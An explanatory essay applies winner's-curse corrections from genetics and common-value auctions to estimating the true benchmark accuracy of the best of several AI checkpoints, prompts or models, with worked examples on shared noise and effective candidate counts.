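# Winner's curse corrections from genetics and auctions, applied to choosing AI checkpoints, prompts and models

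## Why the best score in a group is usually too high

The winner's curse is the tendency of an estimate to exceed the true value when it was selected for being high. The name comes from auctions, and geneticists later applied it to the strongest results of their genome scans. The same effect occurs in AI development, where teams often use a noisy score to pick the best of several candidates. These may be checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights at different points in training), training runs, prompt wordings or finished models. The team runs every candidate on a set of test items, called the selection set, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the team reports that score as the candidate's performance, the figure is usually too high.

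### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats those items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's true score, which is the average it would get over that whole population.

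The standard error measures how far a measured score typically lies from the true score. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. If a team repeatedly drew new sets of 500 items, about two thirds of the scores would fall within 2.05 points of the true score and about 95% within 4 points.

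Miller splits this noise into luck in which items came up and luck in the model's answers, since many models choose their words partly at random. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the second kind. Related items, such as several questions about one passage of text, make the score less certain than the simple formula implies. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Even without related items, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations.

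Noise of this sort biases a score only when someone chooses that score for being the highest. Without that choice, the errors above and below the true score cancel over many draws of items, so the average score equals the true one.

### How picking the highest score adds a bias

Suppose that two checkpoints both have a true accuracy of 70%, and that a crude test independently gives each a score of either 68% or 72% with equal chance. Each checkpoint's score averages 70%, so each score is unbiased. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely. At least one checkpoint gets 72% in three of them, and both get 68% in the fourth, so the higher score averages (72 + 72 + 72 + 68)/4 = 71%. A team that always reports the higher score will therefore overstate the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by one percentage point on average, because choosing the higher score tends to favor scores that are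 high by luck.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how firms pick the best arm of an experiment, gives the general argument. Because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The expected highest score is therefore at least as high as the highest true score. The chosen candidate's true score cannot exceed the highest true score, so its measured score is too high, on average, by at least the difference between the expected highest score and the highest true score.

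The usual error bar does not account for choosing the highest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) write in *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of language-model leaderboards, that each model's score is unbiased on its own, but sorting the scores introduces an effect that no single model's standard error can capture. An error bar of 2.05 points is correct for a checkpoint chosen before anyone saw the scores.

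The overstatement is the selected candidate's luck, meaning its score on the selection set minus its true score. It can't exceed the largest luck in the group, because the winner is part of the group. It reaches that limit when all candidates are equally good, since the luckiest one then wins. When one candidate is so far ahead that noise can't overturn its lead, it wins whatever its luck, and the bias disappears. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a closely related result, that the expected top score exceeds the best true score by the most when all the candidates are equally good. The risk of overstatement is therefore highest in close contests, where teams also rely most on the score.

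### The expected maximum of K draws

How large is the largest piece of luck in a group of K? Measure luck in standard errors and treat it as a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of K independent draws lies below some value x only if all K of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

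κ(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the more general formula, which also covers the second largest draw, the third and so on. The integral needs a computer for most values of K. It equals 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.15 for thirty-nine. The increase is slow, since going from ten candidates to twenty adds a third of a standard error, and going from twenty to thirty-nine adds less.

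A popular shortcut for κ, √(2 ln K), is accurate only for very large groups. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct value is 1.03, and for twenty it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87. κ also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tabulate worst cases over noise of any shape, and their constant for twenty independent, identically distributed errors works out at about 3.0 standard errors. Averages over 500 right-or-wrong items lie close to a bell curve unless the accuracy is near 0 or 100%, so 1.87 is reasonable there, but it might not be with a dozen items.

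### Genome scans and auctions

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests up to millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for association with a trait such as height or a disease. Researchers estimate each variant's effect size from their sample and report the variants that pass a strict significance test, usually a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in twenty million tests. When other researchers measure the reported variants in new people, the effects tend to be smaller. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, attribute the drop to the selection of variants in the first study.

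In a common-value auction, the item for sale is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder can only estimate its value. Drilling rights are the standard example, since a tract holds the same oil whoever pumps it. Each company does its own survey, and some surveys come out too high and others too low. If companies bid in line with their surveys, the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high even if every survey is unbiased. *Winners curse*, a web page on genetic statistics, compares the top variants in a genome scan to winning bids for this reason.

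| | Genome-wide association study | Common-value auction | Choosing a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is selected | The variants with the strongest results | The bidder with the highest bid | The checkpoint with the highest score |
| What the noise is | Which people were in the sample | Errors in each bidder's own estimate | Which items were in the test, and chance in the answers |
| What the true value is | The variant's effect in the whole population | The worth of the item, the same for all bidders | The checkpoint's accuracy over all items of that kind |

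Auctions differ from genetic studies and checkpoint selection in ways that affect the arithmetic. The item in an auction has a single true value, so all disagreement among the estimates is error. Each variant or checkpoint has its own true value, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Bidders also tend to make separate errors, whereas checkpoints that answer the same 500 items share much of their error.

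Genome scans select variants in two ways at once, and each way creates a bias. Forde and colleagues report that Dudbridge and Newcombe distinguish ranking bias, which comes from being placed at or near the top of a long list, from selection bias, which comes from having to pass a cut-off. "Threshold bias" is a clearer name for the second, because people also use "selection bias" for the whole phenomenon. Threshold bias arises because a study that had underestimated the association might never have detected the variant (Jiang, Gill and colleagues, 2022).

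Threshold bias can occur even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change to an AI system that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the measured difference. Over all tests, the measured difference is right on average. But if a team keeps the change only when it appears to be an improvement, the measurements in those tests are too favorable by about 1.53 standard errors on average. Ranking bias, by contrast, depends on how many rivals there were and how close they were. In genetics, Forde and colleagues point out that methods which correct each variant separately, using only the cut-off, can correct only threshold bias. Correcting ranking bias requires using the estimates for all the variants together.

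A team that keeps its top-scoring checkpoint, whatever the score, introduces ranking bias. If the team also announces the result only when that score beats last month's model, it adds threshold bias.

### Twenty checkpoints and 500 items

Consider a team that has saved 20 checkpoints from one training run and scores them all on the same 500 items. The quantities are:

- true accuracies that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints (the true spread)
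- a standard error of 2.05 points for each score
- a correlation of 0.8 between the noise in any two checkpoints' scores
- an observed average of 70.0 and an observed best of 72.5.

The team sees only the last line directly. It can compute the standard error and estimate the correlation from the item-by-item results, but it has to infer the true spread. The estimate of how much of the winner's 2.5-point lead over the average is luck depends on how many of these facts the calculation uses.

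**Equal candidates, independent noise.** Suppose all 20 checkpoints are equally good and their noise is independent, as if each had answered a separate set of 500 items. The winner is then the luckiest of 20 draws, and its score is too high on average by κ(20) times the standard error, which is 1.87 × 2.05, or about 3.8 points. That is more than the lead the team observed, which suggests that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

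**Equal candidates, correlated noise.** The checkpoints in fact answered the same items, so if the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together. This shared noise doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. With a correlation of 0.8, it makes up 80% of the noise variance. The remaining 20% is specific to each checkpoint and has a standard deviation of 2.05 × √0.2, or 0.92 points. Only this part contributes to the expected overstatement, which falls to 1.87 × 0.92, or about 1.7 points.

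Miller's formula for comparing two models relies on the same cancellation. For two of these checkpoints, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 points if they answer separate items and 1.3 if they answer the same ones. Viakhirev and colleagues measured how this affects selection, using eight configurations of one language model and a budget of 64 items from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, the top score exceeded the true score of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered a separate eight items, the excess was 18.9 points. Part of that difference comes from having eight items per configuration instead of 64, and part comes from the noise no longer being shared.

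Shared noise does not affect the average overstatement, because it is as likely to be negative as positive, but it does affect each individual test. In the example it has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the observed average of 70.0 could easily have been 68 or 72 with the same checkpoints. The example sets the observed average equal to the true average for convenience, but a real team could not tell from these scores whether the two were equal.

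**Candidates that truly differ, with correlated noise.** Now suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each checkpoint's distance from the group average combines a real difference, with variance 1, and its own noise, with variance 0.84 (the square of 0.92). The total variance is 1.84, which gives a standard deviation of 1.36. The best of 20 scores should be 1.87 × 1.36, or 2.5 points, above the average, which is the lead the team observed. Noise makes up 0.84/1.84, or 46%, of the variance, and for normally distributed quantities it makes up the same share of the winner's lead on average. We therefore expect the winning score to be too high by 46% of 2.5 points, or about 1.2, and the other 1.4 points or so of the lead to be real.

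This is a case of a formula that Hu and Tang derive for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the best one. The formula gives the overstatement as (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores around their group average and h² is the share of that variance due to real differences. They tested it on Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. The researchers chose the best version on a small set of items, then measured its score on held-out items, which had played no part in the choice. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the share of the winner's measured advantage that survived differed from the predicted h² by 0.064 on average. Where a few rewrites were extremely bad, the formula tended to predict that too much of the advantage would survive, because a bell curve fits such a group poorly. With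 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the advantage survived.

Using more items reduces the overstatement, and the proportional reduction is larger when the checkpoints really differ. Increasing the number of items from 500 to 2,000 halves every standard error, which also halves the overstatement among equal checkpoints, from 1.7 points to about 0.9. In the third case, the overstatement falls from 1.2 points to about 0.4, because real differences now have more influence on which checkpoint scores highest.

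### What to report and which to choose

The team must decide what score to report for the winner and which checkpoint to use. People often treat these as one decision, but a method that improves one answer can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. For example, subtracting 1.2 points from all 20 scores would make the reported score more accurate but would not change which checkpoint the team chooses.

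Berman and colleagues make the separation exact with three quantities. The overstatement is the winner's score minus its own true value. The excess over the best candidate is the winner's score minus the highest true value in the group. The MMLU-Pro figures above are of this second kind, so they are lower than the overstatement would be. Regret is the highest true value minus the true value of the selected candidate, which equals the overstatement minus the excess. In the example, the best of the 20 checkpoints has an expected true accuracy of 71.9%. The checkpoint that the team selects has an expected true accuracy of 71.4% and an average score of 72.5%. The overstatement is therefore about 1.2 points, the excess about 0.7, and the regret about 0.5. By choosing this checkpoint, the team loses only the 0.5 points of regret in accuracy, while the 1.2-point overstatement is an error in its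 estimate of how accurate the checkpoint is.

In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected scores were the best way to choose an option whenever the options truly differed. For estimating the winner's value, they recommend the uncorrected score only when the true differences are large. When the differences were small or absent, the least biased estimates came from cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another.

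## How bidders in auctions allow for having won

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, first described the winner's curse in print. In their 1971 paper, they asked why the industry had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their conclusion that the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union", leaving out the years before 1950.

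The US government sells these rights by sealed bid. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) explains that companies may make seismic surveys before a sale but may not drill, and that the highest bidder pays what it bid. Companies interpret seismic data very differently, and only 39% of the tracts that attracted bids between 1954 and 1979 were productive, so bids varied widely. Thaler reports that Capen and his co-authors found that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

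The engineers argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. *On Competitive Bidding* later tested this hypothesis with a formal model and showed that it holds much more generally.

Atlantic had learned this from experience. In *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, Capen recalls a Gulf sale at which the company bought virtually everything it bid on and then had budget trouble for a couple of years. Before the next sale, several departments lowered their figures without knowing that others were doing the same. The geologists lowered the estimated odds of finding oil, the geophysicists reduced the estimated size of the targets, and Campbell took off another 30% or so. The bids were so low that Atlantic bought nothing. The company needed to work out the right reduction and apply it only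 once.

### Valuing the prize as if your estimate were the highest

A bid matters only if it wins, so a bidder should ask what the prize would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of all N, and base its bid on that figure. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, note that this applies no matter how unlikely the bidder is to win.

Suppose every estimate equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution. A bidder with an estimate of x and no other information should value the prize at x. If x is the highest of N estimates, its error is the largest of N errors, so the bidder should value the prize at x minus the expected largest error.

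For normal errors, the expected largest error is κ(N) standard deviations, where κ is the same function as for the luckiest of K candidates. With ten bidders and a standard deviation of $15 million, the correction is 1.54 × $15 million, or about $23 million.

The arithmetic is simpler when errors are uniform, meaning that every error between −e and +e is equally likely. On average, N such errors divide the range into N + 1 equal gaps, each 2e/(N + 1) wide. The largest error lies one gap below the top, so its expected value is

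e − 2e/(N + 1) = e(N − 1)/(N + 1)

With four bidders the correction is 3e/5, or 0.6e, and with seven it is 6e/8, or 0.75e. If estimates can be off by up to $12, a bidder with an estimate of $100 should value the prize at $92.80 against three rivals and at $91 against six.

The calculation assumes that the bidder knew nothing about the value beforehand. A company that knows most tracts are nearly worthless has reason to distrust a high estimate even if no one else bids. The calculation also assumes that all bidders are equally good at estimating and turn estimates into bids by the same rule, so the highest estimate produces the highest bid.

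When a bidder who makes this correction wins, its original estimate will still have been too high on average, but its bid will have allowed for that. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, complains that economists use "winner's curse" for two things. Some mean the gap between the estimate and the value, which affects even a perfectly rational winner, while others mean the losses of bidders who ignore that gap. The first meaning is the one that applies to benchmark scores.

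### Lowering a bid to keep a profit

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. If all bidders subtract only the expected largest error from their estimates, the winner breaks even on average, so a bidder who wants a profit must bid lower. Thompson and Wright, in *Equilibrium Bidding Strategies in Common-Value Sealed-Bid Auctions*, separate the reduction for error from the reduction for profit. They look for an equilibrium, which is an amount to subtract that no bidder can gain by changing if everyone else subtracts it.

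In their example, ten bidders have normal errors with a standard deviation of 15, and the correction for having won is 23.1. If nine of them subtract 23.1, the tenth does best by subtracting 30.6, because it wins less often but makes money when it does. If the nine subtract 31.1, the tenth does best by subtracting only 23.6. In equilibrium, every bidder subtracts 26.4. Of that, 23.1 corrects the estimate, and the rest, a little over 3, is the winner's average profit.

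In equilibrium, bidders with uniform errors reduce their bids by exactly e, however many of them there are. The correction for having won grows with N, but the profit margin, 2e/(N + 1), shrinks by the same amount. Thaler describes these as opposing effects of competition. More rivals make it more likely that the winner has overestimated, which is a reason to bid less, but they also make it harder to win, which is a reason to bid more. The two effects cancel here, so nobody could tell from the bids alone that the correction had grown.

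In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Raising the bid by a dollar changes the outcome only if the best rival bid lies within that dollar, in which case the two highest estimates are practically tied. The bidder should raise its bid if the prize would then be worth more than the price, and lower it if the prize would be worth less. The best bid is the value of the prize given that the highest rival estimate equals the bidder's own. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, prove that no bidder can gain by departing from this rule when the others follow it.

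A tie is weaker evidence of an overestimate than an outright win, because another bidder's estimate was just as high. For uniform errors, Thompson and Wright's formula for the second-price reduction is e(N − 2)/N, which is zero with two bidders. The table gives the reductions for errors of up to $12.

| | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for having the highest estimate | $7.20 | $9.00 |
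| Further reduction to keep a profit, first-price auction | $4.80 | $3.00 |
| Total reduction, first-price auction | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Total reduction, second-price auction | $6.00 | $8.57 |

Only the first row estimates what the prize is worth to a bidder who has won. The other rows also depend on the payment rule and on what rivals do.

Atlantic combined its adjustments into one number: according to AAPG Explorer, its strategy was to bid about 30% of its estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Capen's team assumed that errors were lognormal, meaning that an estimate is off by some factor rather than by some number of dollars. The natural correction is then to divide the estimate, and the divisor can be large where the highest bid is often several times the lowest.

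Taking a fixed percentage off every estimate protects the winner from overpaying only if the percentage is large enough for the number of bidders and the size of their errors. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Kagel points out that if every company takes off 30%, the company with the highest estimate still wins.

### Do bidders make the correction?

Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions with 419 business students. Each prize, a jar of coins or a batch of paper clips, was worth $8.00, though the students did not know this. Their average estimate was $5.13, which should have protected them against overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Group sizes ranged from 4 to 26, and the number of rivals had no significant effect on what individual students bid. Winners in larger groups therefore tended to have overestimated the prize by more, but had not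 lowered their bids to allow for this.

These bidders were beginners who got no feedback between auctions, and Kagel notes that a few wildly inflated bids strongly influenced the averages. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, gave bidders more chance to learn. They drew a value at random and gave each bidder an estimate with a uniform error of known maximum size, so the correction above applied almost exactly. After each auction they showed everyone the bids, the estimates and the true value. All the bidders had been in at least one earlier experiment of this kind.

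In groups of three or four, winners made an average profit of $4.32, compared with an equilibrium profit of $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.82. The share of winning bids that exceeded the corrected value of the prize rose from 19% to 54%. Bidders had apparently learned roughly how much to lower their bids in small groups without learning why, and in larger groups they bid more aggressively instead of less.

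Hansen and Lott proposed a different explanation for the overbidding. The experimenters gave bidders a small cash balance and sent them home once they had lost it, so a bidder with little left risked little by bidding too high. Kagel replies that nearly all bidders had enough cash to make overbidding a bad gamble, and that Lind and Plott got similar results in experiments that almost eliminated bankruptcy. Kagel adds that Hansen and Lott's explanation predicts the most reckless bids in small groups, which is the opposite of what happened. These replies seem convincing.

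Other experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in reasoning about what winning implies. Thaler describes a problem, devised by Samuelson and Bazerman, with no rival bidders. A company is worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, with all values equally likely, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that at least matches it. If they accept an offer of $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to them, or $30 on average, and so $45 on average to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason, yet over 90% of subjects made one. When 69 business students played 20 rounds with feedback, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

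Professional experience does not reliably help. Thaler reports that managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in laboratory auctions. The experimenters concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade that did not work in the laboratory. The way an auction is presented also affects bids. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares two strategically equivalent auctions, one in which bidders are unsure of a prize's value and one in which they are unsure of a probability. Subjects bid too much in the first and less than the equilibrium amount in the second. With enough practice, bidders avoid the worst losses. Kagel finds that very experienced laboratory bidders make money on average, though still much less than they could.

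### The dispute over oil leases

Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret, because whether bidders overpaid depends on what each lease turned out to be worth. Thaler compares two studies of the same Gulf sales. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. About 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% made a profit. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that the companies made money and would have done so even if oil prices had never risen. The studies differed in several other assumptions besides the discount rate, but that rate matters a great deal because a well can produce for decades. The first study discounted future income at 12.5% a year in nominal terms, and the second at 5% after inflation.

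The second study still found signs of overbidding. It calculated how much profit each of 18 frequent bidders would have made if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant and its rivals' bids had stayed the same. Twelve of them should have bid less. The median firm would have profited most by bidding 68% of what it actually bid, and Texaco by bidding 15%. Kagel adds that average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, which is consistent with the winner's curse. But most tracts drew fewer than six bids, and Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred the explanation that companies may have made the right correction for the number of rivals they expected and then met more.

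Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter tested bidding directly, using oil leases sold between 1954 and 1970. If a company bids in its own best interest, its bid and its chance of winning with that bid together imply how much it thinks the tract is worth. This implied value is the company's estimate given a tie for the highest bid because, as in Milgrom and Weber's argument, a small change in a bid matters only when a rival has bid almost the same. The economists compared these implied values with what the tracts eventually yielded. Hendricks and colleagues cite this work as evidence that oil leases are common-value assets.

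On tracts with more than six potential bidders, the two matched over the middle range of bids, as they should in equilibrium. On less competitive tracts, companies tended to overestimate the value, especially when they bid high. The economists also tested a model in which companies judge their chances of winning correctly but ignore that winning suggests the tract is worth less. They rejected that model for both groups of tracts. Among the tracts on which a company made a given bid, those it won were worth less on average than the full set, by $2.7 million on the less competitive tracts and $6.1 million on the more competitive ones.

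These sales took place before Capen and his co-authors published. If the last study is right, the large companies were already, on average, making about the right allowance where competition was strongest. Individual firms such as Texaco could still have made serious mistakes. In the laboratory, by contrast, bidders did worst in the larger groups. The oil companies had much more at stake and, by the later sales, years of results to learn from.

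### Applying the correction to benchmark scores

To apply the auction correction to a benchmark, take the best of K scores and subtract κ(K) standard errors. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, calculate the expected top score exactly for right-or-wrong items. They consider 1,000 independent classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, each with a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 3,000 items, the top score averages 91.73%. The bell-curve formula gives 91.8%, so little is lost by using it. The number of items matters more than the number of classifiers:

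| Classifiers | Test items | Expected top score when every true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

An uncorrected top score sets an unfair standard for new classifiers. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, significantly better than the other 1,000 by the usual test. It has only a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score of 91.73%.

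For the 20 checkpoints, the correction is 3.8 points, which reduces the winning score from 72.5% to about 68.7%. This is below the group average of 70.0%, so the team would be reporting that its chosen checkpoint is worse than the average one. The result is implausible because the correction relies on assumptions that suit auctions but not these checkpoints.

The correction's most important assumption is that all candidates are equally good. That holds in a common-value auction, but the checkpoints differ in true accuracy, so the correction removes the real part of the winner's lead as well as the part due to luck. Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for the disappointment that arises when options differ in true value, and it needs a different correction.

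The errors must also be independent, but those of checkpoints that answer the same 500 items are not. Leaving out their shared noise reduces the correction to 1.7 points, as in the earlier calculation for equally good checkpoints. Another way to handle similar candidates is to replace K with a smaller, effective number.

Finally, the team must know K. Oil companies had to guess how many rivals they would face, and a development team may not have counted its candidates. K should include every candidate that the team would have kept if it had scored highest, even prompts that someone tried once and forgot. κ grows slowly with K, so a team that counts 20 candidates when there were 40 makes its correction only about 0.6 points too small.

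Even when all three assumptions hold, the team has information that a bidder lacks, because it sees all 20 scores. In a sealed-bid auction, each company sees only its own estimate and must rely on the average size of the largest error to correct it. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the group average would be the best estimate of their shared accuracy, with a typical error of about 0.5 points. The winning score minus 3.8 would have a typical error of about 1.1 points, because it ignores the other 19 scores.

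Auctions in which bidders can see one another's behavior show the same thing. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, and the others reveal something about their estimates when they drop out. Kagel explains that with uniform errors, the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates contains everything the estimates reveal about the value. A bidder who knows both can use the midpoint and doesn't need the average correction. In Kagel and Levin's larger groups, announcing the lowest estimate reduced the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, although theory predicted an increase of $1.78. They attribute the fall to the most optimistic bidders, who could now see that they had overestimated.

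The strategic parts of auction theory do not apply to choosing a checkpoint. Checkpoints do not respond to one another, and the team pays no price that depends on the score, so it has no reason to subtract a further amount for profit or to consider what a tie would imply. Using a complete bidding rule, such as Atlantic's 30%, would combine a correction for luck with an irrelevant profit margin.

The auction correction works best for runs whose scores differ almost entirely because of noise. The clearest case is a single model that chooses its words partly at random and is run several times on the same test. Its true accuracy is the same each time, just as the prize is worth the same to every bidder. Training runs that follow the same recipe from different random starting points may come close to this case if their true accuracies are nearly equal.

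In such cases, the spread of the scores around their average estimates the noise that matters, because noise shared by all the runs does not affect the spread. If a developer runs a model five times, gets scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and publishes only the best, that score is too high by about 1.16 × 0.5, or 0.6 points. A reader who knows the number of runs and their spread can subtract this excess without seeing the other four scores, much as a bidder can correct its own estimate without seeing anyone else's.

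Using the observed spread for the 20 checkpoints, 1.36 points, would also remove the absurd result. The correction would be 2.5 points and the corrected score 70.0%, equal to the group average. That is about 1.4 points too low for the checkpoint the team selected, because the checkpoints are not equally good.

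## How similarity among candidates changes the size of the correction

To account for the noise that its checkpoints share, a team can either use a smaller standard error in the auction correction and keep the count of 20, or keep the full standard error and use a smaller count.

### Shared and individual noise

Hu and Tang split the error in each candidate's measurement into two parts. Applied to benchmark scores, the split is:

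score of candidate k = true accuracy of k + c + ηₖ

Here c is the shared noise and ηₖ is the individual noise of candidate k. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's removes c, so shared noise cannot affect the ranking. De la Pena and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to every candidate's running total does not change how much bias selection adds.

For equally good candidates, the correction is therefore κ(K) times the standard deviation of the individual noise, which the team has to estimate.

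### Estimating the two parts from item-by-item results

The estimate needs a table with a row for each item and a column for each candidate, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It relies on a standard formula, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies to pairs of models:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance term measures how far A and B succeed and fail on the same items. The calculation has four steps:

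1. For each pair of candidates, subtract one column from the other, which gives +1, 0 or −1 for each item.
2. Take the variance of these differences over the items and halve it, because each difference contains the individual noise of two candidates.
3. Average the result over all pairs and divide by the number of items. This is the variance of the individual noise in a score.
4. Subtract it from the average squared standard error. The remainder is the variance of the shared noise.

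In the running example, two checkpoints that are both 70% accurate disagree on about 42 of the 500 items, or 8.4%. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.084 per item. Halving that, dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of 0.92 points used earlier.

A real gap between two checkpoints does not distort this estimate, because step 2 computes the variance around the average difference. The model treats all pairs as equally similar, but neighboring checkpoints are probably more alike than distant ones, so the 0.92 is an average over pairs.

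### How similar real candidates are

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, this implies that their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Given the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this corresponds to a slightly higher correlation of roughly 0.6.

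Checkpoints from one training run are probably more alike than models from different developers, so a correlation of 0.8 is reasonable for the example, but a team should measure its own. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected overstatement among 20 equally good checkpoints would be 2.7 points instead of 1.7.

The correlation also depends on how the models produce their answers. Each model draws its answers separately, so randomness in the answers adds noise specific to each candidate. The choice of items adds such noise only where candidates find different items hard. Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error of their difference due to the choice of items was about a sixth of that due to randomness in the answers. Averaging each item's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the measured difference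 between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. For closely related candidates, running each item several times can therefore remove most of the candidate-specific noise without new items.

### The effective number of candidates

The other approach replaces K with an effective number of candidates, the number of independent candidates that would produce the same selection bias. *The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates this number for pools of 105 to 111 prompts. The researchers used four tables showing which items each prompt got right, covering two small language models and three text-classification tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), Subj (whether a sentence is subjective) and AG News (the topic of a news story).

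They then varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The overstatement in the winning prompt's score grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. On Subj, it reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items.

The study estimates the effective number in two ways. The first, the spectral participation ratio, uses the correlations between candidates' item-by-item results. If λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, the ratio is

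(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective number of independent candidates is K², where K is the actual number of candidates, divided by the sum of all the squared correlations in their correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. It is K when the candidates are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. For 20 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, it is 400/(20 + 380 × 0.8²), or about 1.5.

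The second estimator finds the number of independent candidates that would have produced the observed selection gap. If the 20 checkpoints are equally good, the gap is 1.7 points, or 0.84 standard errors. Since κ(3) is 0.85, they behave like about three independent candidates. If their true accuracies differ by the amount assumed in the example, the gap is 1.2 points, which is what two equally good, independent candidates would produce.

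On the real prompts, both estimators gave the pools an effective number of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. A correction based on the raw count overshot so much that the uncorrected score was more accurate. A correction based on the effective number had less bias and lower mean squared error, and its 90% intervals contained the true value more often. These results imply that similarity among candidates reduces the bias relative to the independent case, although the preprint describes similarity as increasing it.

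The effective numbers are also hard to reconcile with a bias of 8.8 points. On 100 right-or-wrong items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so picking the best of 3.5 independent prompts should overstate the winner's accuracy by at most about 4.7 points. The mismatch is probably because the preprint's corrections, which are union bounds, use the shortcut √(2 ln N) in place of κ. With N = 3.5, the shortcut allows a bias of up to 7.9 points. In the example, working backwards with the shortcut gives an effective number of 1.4 instead of 3, so an effective number is safe to use only with the formula that produced it.

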